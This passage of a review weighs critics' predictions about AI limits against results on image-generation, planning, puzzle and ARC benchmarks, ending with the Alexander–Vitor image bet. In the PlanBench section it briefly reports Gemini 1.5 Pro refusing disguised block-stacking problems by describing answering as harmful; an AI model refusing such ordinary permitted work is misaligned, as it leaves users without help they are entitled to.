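The most recent results for the leading commercial models come from an 801-prompt test by Hu and colleagues from October 2026. They designed every prompt to include at least one thing that is very hard to generate, such as 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A picture passes the strict version of the test only if it meets all the hard requirements in its prompt.

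To check a picture that should show 23 dice, the grader draws a box around each die, checks the boxes, and has an ordinary program count the dice and add up the numbers, instead of asking a model whether there are 23. On a sample of questions that needed this kind of marking, this method raised agreement with human judges from 68% to 92%. The grader leaves out tasks when it can't mark the picture reliably, which happens more often with weaker models, so the models' scores do not cover exactly the same tasks.

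| System | All tasks | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D | Counterfactual scenes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9% | 17.1% | 11.2% | 27.8% | 41.5% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 15.1% | 10.4% | 9.9% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | 14.9% | 13.2% | 18.4% | 23.0% | 30.4% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 24.3% | 12.5% | 33.0% | 62.2% |
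| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the picture | 40.5% | 40.8% | 26.7% | 38.4% | 65.4% |

These percentages are more useful for comparing systems than for judging how well they handle ordinary requests, which the test leaves out. The best result came from a language model that wrote a program to draw each image instead of generating it directly, though the pictures were less attractive. Belle and Marcus would count that as a neurosymbolic success. Rewriting the prompts helped most when the model had to compute something before drawing. It didn't help with spatial tasks, so the weakness there is probably in the generator itself.

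### Colours and reversed relations

Simple attribute binding, which here means giving two objects the right two colours, is scored *met*. It is one of GenEval's six categories, and a model that often swapped colours could not score 97% on the benchmark with human judges. Binding errors still occur in busier scenes. In 2025 Marcus gave Google's Imagen 4 a prompt from the original essay, which asked for a stack of a red cone, a grey cube and a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. It again got the combination wrong.

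Image generators have had more trouble with reversed relations. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Conwell and Ullman's 75 prompts on DALL-E 3, after rewording 25 of them to satisfy its content rules. They made sure the prompts were used as submitted, without the rewriting that OpenAI's products normally add. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation tested in both studies. For *in*, *on* and *near*, raters accepted more than 80% of DALL-E 3's pictures, compared with less than 40% of DALL-E 2's.

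The researchers then took 30 of the prompts and swapped the two things in each, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. Accuracy fell significantly, most of all for *on*, *in* and *chasing*. It hardly changed for *near* and *touching*, which mean the same in either direction. Another 60 prompts combined two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder, and DALL-E 3 did badly on most of the combinations.

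Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to unusual scenes being rare in the training data. That is plausible, but their measurement supports it only weakly. They used GPT-3 to estimate how likely each prompt was as a piece of text, and these estimates had a correlation of just 0.09 with the raters' verdicts.

Marcus has returned to the horse and the astronaut twice. Early in 2024, Marcus added a bowl of cherries to the prompt because the original had become famous, and DALL-E 3 failed. Google's Gemini succeeded only after several rounds of correction, and then in one picture out of three. Marcus concluded that there had been no progress on compositionality, which is hard to reconcile with how much models had improved on Conwell and Ullman's relations. In 2025, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Imagen 4 failed four times out of four. The essay acknowledged that OpenAI's o3 did better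 on some of the old examples, but o3 could not draw a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right that showed 3:20. When Marcus asked for a tree on top of a monkey, ChatGPT drew the tree growing out of the monkey.

The next year's models could draw the horse. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted another user's picture, made with OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. This is much harder than Marcus's prompt, and every relation in the picture is correct. But it is only one picture, perhaps the best of several, and the prompt included the helpful detail that the riders were balancing on top of each other. Nobody has yet published a rerun of the reversed prompts on a 2026 model with repeated attempts and independent raters. The verdict is *narrowed*, because the famous example now works but the leading generators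 still fail most of the hardest spatial and counterfactual prompts.

### Unusual parts and labelled diagrams

An image generator that can draw a bicycle may still be unable to identify its parts by their function. Davis and Marcus began testing this on DALL-E 2 in the autumn of 2022, with requests such as an airplane with an eagle's wings or a bicycle on which the parts you push with your feet are orange. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, repeated 17 of these prompts with ChatGPT-4o. The model had three attempts at each prompt, and Davis explained what was wrong after every failure. It failed 11 of the 17 prompts in November 2024 and four in July 2025.

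It drew the four-eared rabbit correctly at the first attempt, along with a cat with human hands and a violin with no bridge. The four failures were:

- the airplane, which had both an eagle's wings and its own
- a coffee cup with many holes, which was full of coffee
- the bicycle with orange pedals, because only one pedal was visible
- a bicycle with no wheels, because the chain was wrong

Davis then wrote a new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and the model failed that too. One version had the pedals in positions that would make the bicycle impossible to ride. Davis's grading is strict in places, since a cup with holes is what the prompt asked for, but the pedals and the chain are real errors about how a bicycle works. Davis called the improvement very substantial, but its size is uncertain because the results come from one run per prompt and a single judge.

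Image generators still had difficulty leaving out parts of things in 2026. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asks every new generator for the silhouette of a spider without its left front leg. ChatGPT Images 2.0 was the first to remove a leg, but it removed the wrong one, and an attempt to fix this produced a five-legged spider with a fragment floating nearby. Another user later got the right picture after a few attempts. A leg is easy to leave out of a drawing, but almost every spider in the training data has eight.

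To label a diagram, a model has to identify the parts, spell their names and put each label in the right place. When Marcus asked Imagen 4 to label the parts of a bicycle in 2025, many of the labels were not words. ChatGPT-4o did better in Davis's reruns that July, correctly labelling a part of a ladder that people stand on and the parts of a bicycle that roll on the ground, but those prompts needed only one or two labels. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) discussed a wrongly labelled map in a presentation, which had a watermark from OpenAI's tools, and compared it with absurd labels that GPT-5 had produced a year earlier. Spelling is no longer the main problem, since text was Nano Banana Pro's highest-scoring category on the hard prompts of October 2026. But models still put labels on the wrong things in real documents. Unusual parts and labels are both scored *narrowed*.

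### Counting and crowded scenes

Judging by GenEval's high human scores, current models rarely fail with two, three or four objects. They are less reliable with larger numbers. Kamath and colleagues used counts up to seven and found that counting was among the leading models' weakest skills, along with spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing". With 35 objects or 23 dice, the best image generator fails most of the time. The language model that wrote drawing code did more than twice as well on quantities, presumably because a program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times. Counting is therefore scored as *narrowed*.

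Image generators also have difficulty with prompts that describe many objects, even if the prompts give no numbers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Easier Painting Than Thinking*, wrote prompts that describe about 25 objects, about 20 properties of one object, or about 15 relations. A model then answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each picture. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists scores of 85.7% for objects and 72.6% for relations for Nano Banana, with GPT-Image-1 within two points on both. These are good scores for single items, but if the errors were independent, Nano Banana would get all 25 objects right in about one picture in 50, and all 15 relations in fewer than one in 100. Someone who only wants a pleasant picture of a busy kitchen may not notice the errors, but anyone who needs the kitchen exactly as described will have to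 correct the picture by hand.

### Negation

A test of negation shouldn't reward a model for being right by luck. Most cups don't fly, so a model that ignored the word "not" would still draw an acceptable picture of a cup that is not flying. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using properties that the objects could plausibly have. They also required every named object to appear, so that a model can't satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. They paired positive and negated prompts of equal complexity and generated 211,200 pictures with eleven setups using open-weight models, which anyone can download.

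With one colour in the prompt, accuracy was 85.0% when the prompt asked for the colour and 31.3% when it ruled the colour out. A model that ignored the negation would have passed at most 15% of the time, so the negation had some effect, but usually not enough. In 41.5% of all failed requirements, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden. Negation affected spatial relations less, and "near" and "far" were almost as accurate with it as without it, though both were under 50%.

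Image generators handle negation poorly, probably because of their training data. People write captions about what is in a picture and hardly ever add that a cup is not red, so the word "red" nearly always appears with a picture of something red. Replacing the text encoder of an old Stable Diffusion model with one trained on negation raised its overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

The researchers did not test any of the leading commercial systems, which may do much better. If a language model rewrites "a non-red cup" as "a blue cup", the generator no longer has to handle the negation, and ChatGPT-4o drew a violin with no bridge eight months after failing to do so. On this evidence, the prediction about negation is *narrowed*, because individual examples now work but open generators mostly fail the controlled test when the negated property is a colour.

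### Whether scaling can close the gap

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) made the strongest recent version of the critics' argument in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey presented at the AAAI conference. They reviewed how image generators handle negation, counting and spatial relations, and concluded that "simple scaling cannot bridge this gap". They gave three causes: training data contain almost no explicit negations, attention works with continuous quantities and so is "fundamentally unsuitable for discrete logic", and benchmarks reward pictures that look plausible over those that meet the requirements.

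Vatsa and colleagues seem to be right about the data, as the negation results show. Their argument about attention is much weaker, because the language models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also use attention and greatly improved the results on tasks that involve exact numbers and rules. Vatsa and colleagues also report that performance collapses when a prompt combines several requirements, which they take as evidence that the requirements interfere with one another. The calculation for GenEval 2 suggests that most of this collapse comes from ordinary errors compounding across the requirements.

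Later models have continued to improve. On the hard prompts of *GenOlympiad*, OpenAI's successive generators scored 5.2%, 6.0%, 10.2% and 14.9%, and the last was released six months after the survey. Their scores on quantity and precision rose from 2.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the improvement came from larger models and how much from better data, training or planning, so the results can't refute a claim about *simple* scaling. They count against the survey's broader conclusion that progress will require fundamental advances instead of "incremental adjustments to existing architectures". The prediction that scaling alone won't be enough is *still standing*, because no one has tested these abilities while changing only the size of the model.

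| Claimed weakness | Verdict | Critics' later view |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attribute binding | Met | Marcus: still fails with several blocks (2025) |
| Reversed relations | Narrowed | Marcus: still fails, though some models do better (2025) |
| Unusual or missing parts | Narrowed | Davis: very substantially improved, with room for more (2025) |
| Labels on diagrams | Narrowed | Marcus: text is better, but bicycle labels are still wrong (2025) |
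| Counting | Narrowed | Vatsa and colleagues: needs fundamental advances (2026) |
| Negation | Narrowed | Vatsa and colleagues: the same (2026) |
| Simple scaling cannot close the gap | Still standing (untested) | Vatsa and colleagues made the claim in 2026 |

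## Controlled tests of planning and abstract puzzles

Planning problems and logic puzzles are much easier to grade than pictures. A short program can check each move of a proposed solution against the rules. Researchers can also make the problems as long as they like and write ones that no model has seen. Kambhampati and Chollet both based their best-known claims on such tests, and researchers at Apple added a third set in 2025.

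### Blocksworld and its disguised version

Kambhampati's group mainly uses Blocksworld, a long-used test in planning research. An agent with one hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another or unstack it, but it can't move a block with another on top.

Suppose C is on A, and B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. Putting A on B as soon as C is out of the way takes longer, because A has to come off again before B can go on C.

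*PlanBench* (2022), the group's collection of planning tests, includes Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle with its terms renamed. Picking up a block becomes "attack", stacking it becomes "overcome", and one object "craves" another instead of sitting on it. The rules are identical, so the renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but a model that depends on remembered descriptions of block stacking should do much worse.

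Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks, and the same number disguised by replacing the block terms with strange words. With no worked example, GPT-4 solved 35% of the ordinary problems and one of the disguised ones. When the prompt explained how to translate the strange words back, it solved 10% of the disguised problems. When the prompt left out that explanation, no model without step-by-step reasoning reached 5% on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro returned refusals that described answering as harmful. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a preliminary human score of 70% for finding the shortest plan on block problems.

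OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, in case the published disguise was in the training data, the model solved 37.3%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up study, found a similar drop on problems about delivering packages.

o1-preview also had trouble with longer plans. It solved 24% of 110 problems that had six to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. When the researchers made 100 small problems impossible, it identified only 27 as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. It cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

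### The newest models

PlanBench is now close to solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, averaged about 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. The model did equally well without the study's main tool, a pipeline that turns a problem into formal planning language. GPT-5.4 did much worse without the pipeline, so planning ability still varies a lot between models.

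Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a far harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generating 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program graded their plans. The researchers then scrambled every name in the problems and repeated the test.

| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, scrambled names (of 360) |
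|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so matching it is impressive. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems is weak evidence that it is the better planner. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved more Blocksworld problems with scrambled names than with ordinary ones (39 against 35), which suggests that differences of a few problems are noise. The conventional planners were also still well ahead in some domains, such as one about planetary rovers, where the best planner solved 34 of 45 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

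Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, even with the names scrambled. For example, it noticed that a set of meaningless rules described Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. Similar problems in its training data may therefore have helped it. But in the four domains it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems with scrambled names than with ordinary ones.

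The models could also write much longer plans than before. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. The models' computing requirements remain a serious drawback. The conventional planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically needed only seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory.

### The case for an outside checker

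Kambhampati's group prefers an arrangement it calls LLM-Modulo, in which a separate program checks the plans that a model proposes. If a plan breaks a rule, the model tries again. The system may never find a plan that passes, but any plan it outputs is correct, provided that the checker is sound and has the right rules. Valmeekam and colleagues reported that in earlier tests this arrangement had solved 82% of a sample of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, using models much cheaper than o1.

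The advice to run a checker on a model's plans has held up better than the claim that language models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve almost a third of the hard problems, and its design doesn't guarantee that its plans will work, so anyone routing real trucks should still run the checker. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) takes a similar approach to the group's, using step-by-step checks to find and correct errors in a model's plan.

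The claim was that language models cannot plan "by themselves". Corrêa and colleagues' models did, on much harder problems than those the claim was based on, so it counts as *met*. Kambhampati's group could answer that the claim was about a different kind of system. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues described o1 as fundamentally different from ordinary language models, calling it an "approximate reasoner" and them "approximate retrievers". GPT-4.1's results fit that distinction well. But a reasoning model is still an autoregressive language model, and the finished model has no outside help.

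The argument for an outside checker still holds because current models don't guarantee correct answers. The 2024 results are too old to show whether these models recognize impossible problems.

### Apple's "Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, when reasoning models seemed to be overcoming the older objections, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that these models failed completely on large enough puzzles. The team used four puzzles of adjustable size and ran 25 attempts at each size, mostly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

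One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which uses disks and pegs. Another was River Crossing, in which *N* actors and their *N* agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. With three pairs and a boat that holds two people, the solution takes 11 crossings.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but it failed River Crossing with only three pairs.

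Two further results seemed more damaging. As the puzzles approached the size where the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy also didn't improve when the prompt included a solution algorithm that the model only had to follow. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

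### The objections and the replies

The first objection was that the models hit their output limit. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, a 15-disk solution needs more than 300,000 tokens, far over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and removed the results for more than 12 disks. But output limits can't explain the failures with eight disks, where a solution takes only about 2,500 tokens and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255.

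Critics also found that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three had no solution, yet the models had received zero for failing to solve them. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They replied that their main finding still held, since the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a partial replication, found that models could solve solvable versions of River Crossing with over 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because a boat for four allows a simple pattern in which two pairs cross, one pair comes back for the next, and so on. Three pairs with a boat for two is a shorter but trickier puzzle, so the number of pairs is a bad measure of difficulty.

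*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same point about the Tower of Hanoi, where the solution is long but each move is easy to work out. It also reported a preliminary test in which models were asked to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the program is standard and the models have probably seen it many times, so writing it is little evidence of reasoning. They compared the objection to that of a student who complains about integrating by hand when software can do it. This is a fair defence of the test, which was about carrying out steps, but a weaker defence of the paper's title. A person who can explain how to solve the puzzle with any number of disks understands it, even if they make a slip somewhere in 255 moves.

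### What the collapse means

Part of the collapse comes from plotting the results against the number of disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, steady error rate per move produces a sharp drop in accuracy. A model with a 0.5% chance of error on each move would solve 86% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and under 1% of ten-disk puzzles. This is the error formula from LeCun's argument, applied to moves instead of tokens.

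A steady error rate doesn't fully explain the failures, though, because a model that typically makes a mistake around move 40 should fail roughly half of the five-disk puzzles, and Claude hardly ever did. Individual moves must also get harder for the model as the puzzle grows. Raju and Netrapalli gave reasoning models a ten-disk puzzle with scrambled disk labels, supplied the method and asked for the first 30 moves. They attribute the failures in such tasks to an accumulation of small inaccuracies, not to an inability to reason.

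Later studies have mostly confirmed the collapse itself. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoided the disputed puzzles by using only the Tower of Hanoi, and found that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at about seven or eight disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine puzzles and reports that performance dropped sharply as the puzzles got larger. *LEAD* (2026), which gave models the best strategy but no tools, attributes the problem to their failure to recover from a mistake.

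None of these studies tested the models of late 2026. Splitting the task up also greatly improves results, since Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle by asking for one move at a time. GPT-5 wrote a 1,729-step plan without tools or outside division of the task, so a model can get well past 200 steps on at least some problems.

The Apple claim is *narrowed*. Models can solve the large Tower of Hanoi puzzles if they write a program or someone else divides up the work, but in published tests without such help, their accuracy still collapses. The evidence that a given model can reliably carry out only a limited number of steps is much stronger than the evidence for a fundamental barrier.

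### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

Chollet would not have been surprised by a machine that is very good at one puzzle and hopeless at another. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy any amount of it with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. With its weights left out, his formula is the average over many tasks of

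*D*/(*P* + *E*)

where *D* is how much the task demands beyond what the system has already met, *P* is the relevant knowledge it starts with, and *E* is the experience it needs to reach a set level of skill. If two programs play a new game equally well and one needed ten practice games while the other needed ten million, the first is the more intelligent, other things being equal.

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test this. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input and get every cell right. In one puzzle, the input shows the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and in the output the line continues until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. The original version had 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule, and Chollet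 kept 200 private. The puzzles require only what he calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that no machine-learning method of the time, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle ARC. He suggested that a system with human-level results on it would be able to do a wide range of tasks that need human-like intelligence, but he called such claims "highly speculative" and warned that ARC might have flaws that let unintelligent programs pass.

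The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for a long time. GPT-3 scored zero, and GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024.

That June, Chollet discussed the results with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He argued that a language model stores a huge number of small programs and fetches the one that fits, but cannot put together a new one on the spot. When Patel asked about a model reaching 80% within a year, Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but did not rule it out. He said he would discount such a result if the model had been trained on millions of similar puzzles, because it would still be relying on memory. If a model reached 80% without training that anticipated the test, he thought we would "quite possibly"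 be on track for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a person.

### The o3 result

Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet had told Patel that average people scored about 85%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the organization that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, now puts the cost of o3's lower score at about $26 per puzzle and its higher score at $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person. For the higher score, o3 generated 1,024 attempts per puzzle.

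Chollet conceded that the result was a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", the inability to recombine learned knowledge to handle new tasks. But he also took the result as support for his view that bigger models alone would not be enough. He guessed, since OpenAI hadn't revealed how o3 worked, that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, which would make it a form of the program synthesis he had been recommending.

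His forecast about the 80% score was wrong, unless o3 doesn't count as a language model. His condition about training is harder to apply, because OpenAI said only that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. That is about 300 puzzles, far fewer than the millions he had in mind. The narrower claim, about models that answer without reasoning first, has held up better. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its latest test, reports that such models still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026.

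### Two successors

Chollet was already planning a harder version of ARC-AGI when o3 arrived. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires more reasoning steps. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the original. Chollet correctly expected o3 to score below 30%, and the version OpenAI released that April scored about 3%. By November 2026, however, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%.

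ARC Prize suspects that training data explains some of this progress. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt doesn't specify which colour each number represents. Gemini 3 Deep Think still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the standard ARC colour code, so its training data clearly included ARC puzzles. This doesn't mean the model had memorized the hidden puzzles, but developers can generate and solve millions of similar ones, and a model trained on those would have less need to adapt to anything new.

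ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was designed to be harder to prepare for. Chollet and colleagues describe it as the first major change of format since 2019. Each task is a small video game on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but has to find out by experiment what these controls do and how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Players score higher the fewer actions they need relative to people playing for the first time, so trying actions at random earns very little.

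When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best models scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. In September, less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions as the baseline on average. The baseline was the median for people who finished the level, so those who gave up didn't make it easier to beat. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

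The score depended heavily on how the model kept track of a game. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% for about $26,000. When it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, it got 99.9% for about $19,000. In August, Chollet had already ruled out software built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher score is therefore valid by his rule, although ARC Prize still thinks a true AGI should succeed in the standard setup.

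The table shows the best results on ARC Prize's leaderboard as of November 20, 2026. The last figure seems to come from the more generous setup, since the leaderboard lists GPT-6 at 99.95%.

| Test | People | Earlier AI result | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 85% on average | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Every puzzle solvable in human testing | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
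| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Every game solvable in human testing | Under 1% (March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

### Whether a new test continues the old claim

*ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human intelligence "definitionally a moving target". This almost invites the complaint that a critic who replaces each test as soon as machines pass it can never be proved wrong.

Chollet has a better defence than most. His definition of intelligence hasn't changed since 2019, when he published it in a paper that also introduced ARC. *On the Measure of Intelligence* listed the puzzles' fixed format as a weakness and suggested letting the test-taker interact with the puzzle and scoring how much feedback they needed, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 does. In 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard,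 each new test is an attempt to find such tasks, and a failure to find any would count against him.

The later versions of ARC continue Chollet's research programme, but they don't change whether he was right to predict that existing methods couldn't approach the original test. If a model passes the original, that prediction is refuted. A prediction about ARC-AGI-2 is a new claim and has to be scored separately.

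After GPT-6 Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design. Such a test may be harder to defend. These abilities are important, but they aren't easy for ordinary people, so the test would no longer measure the kind of gap that Chollet described in 2024. It would then be reasonable to ask whether he can still find one.

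These results don't show that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and OpenAI could have trained its model on many similar games. Chollet also told Patel that scaling up deep learning would keep producing gains but would not lead to AGI. That broader prediction is *still standing*, since no system yet has the full range of human abilities. The ARC results neither confirm nor refute it, because the successful models combined scale with new kinds of training.

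| Claim as first worded | Verdict | Critic's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Kambhampati: language models can't plan by themselves | Met | His group treats reasoning models as a different kind of system (2024) |
| Kambhampati: reliable plans need an outside checker | Still standing (models fail to guarantee their plans) | The same (2024) |
| Shojaee and colleagues: reasoning models collapse on large enough puzzles | Narrowed | Removed some puzzles but kept the conclusion (2025) |
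| Chollet: existing machine learning can't approach ARC (2019) | Met | Says that o3 fixed the main limitation (2024) |
| Chollet: doubtful that a language model will reach 80% on ARC within a year (2024) | Met | Called o3 a breakthrough, but not simply a larger language model (2024) |
| ARC Prize: people will stay more efficient than AI at new games (2026) | Met | Agrees (2026) |
| Chollet: scaling up deep learning won't lead to AGI (2024) | Still standing (no system has done it) | ARC Prize says that GPT-6 Astra isn't AGI (2026) |

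## A settled wager on five image prompts

Scott Alexander and a pseudonymous reader called Vitor had a three-year bet about image generators. They had to agree on a test before either knew the result, whereas Kambhampati and Chollet designed the tests for their own predictions.

### The terms

In June 2022, Alexander was trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, which kept combining the right elements in the wrong way. He wrote that a slightly better language model would probably fix most of this, and that he expected such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research". Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 made these mistakes because it lacked "an actual internal world model". He thought truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning it would take a machine with general human intelligence.

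Alexander first offered to bet on a single picture. Vitor wanted several prompts that combined things in different ways, so Alexander wrote five:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, as stained glass
- a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert, as digital art
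- an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

Alexander reprinted the conditions in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). On June 1, 2025, the two would use the best image generator of the day, which Alexander would choose, to make ten images for each prompt. A prompt passed if at least one image was correct "in every particular". Alexander would win if three of the five prompts passed, and the loser would pay $100. If they disagreed about the images, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

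The number of tries favoured Alexander, since a generator could win with three correct pictures out of 50. Vitor's prediction was therefore a strong one, because it meant that three years of research would not produce even that. The prompts were fairly demanding because several pair an object with an unlikely owner. A generator that relies on which things usually appear together will put the lipstick on the astronaut, as DALL-E 2 did. The wording was sometimes ambiguous. For example, "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" could mean that the man is wearing the hat.

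### A premature victory

DALL-E 2 passed none of the five. That September, Alexander persuaded Google to run the prompts on Imagen and PARTI, two of its unreleased image generators. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so Alexander replaced the people in the prompts with robots. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), he gave Imagen three passes, for the cat, the llama and the farmer. PARTI got two and Stable Diffusion none.

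The third pass was a stretch because Alexander counted a robot as a farmer partly for its little hat. After readers objected, Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, had ten of its raters judge the pictures. Most of them accepted the cat. They split evenly on the best llama picture, where some thought the supposed bell looked like a globe that the robot might be holding. None of them thought any of the robots looked like a farmer.

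Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess what the prompts had been. In the published guesses, nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or lipstick. This is a good check because someone who knows what a picture is supposed to show can easily see it there. Another 20 raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 without knowing which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, so Imagen's lead over DALL-E 2, which had scored zero, was evidently small.

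Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, complained that Alexander had used five homemade questions, allowed ten tries at each, run several models and then celebrated the best result. Alexander also hadn't checked whether Imagen failed at anything that DALL-E 2 could do. Marcus would have preferred Winoground, a caption-matching test with 1,600 items. To show how little five results prove, he pointed out that a fair coin has a 1 in 32 chance of landing heads five times in a row. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows how often a generator would put a bell on a llama's tail by luck, but picking the best of several models does make a lucky result more likely.

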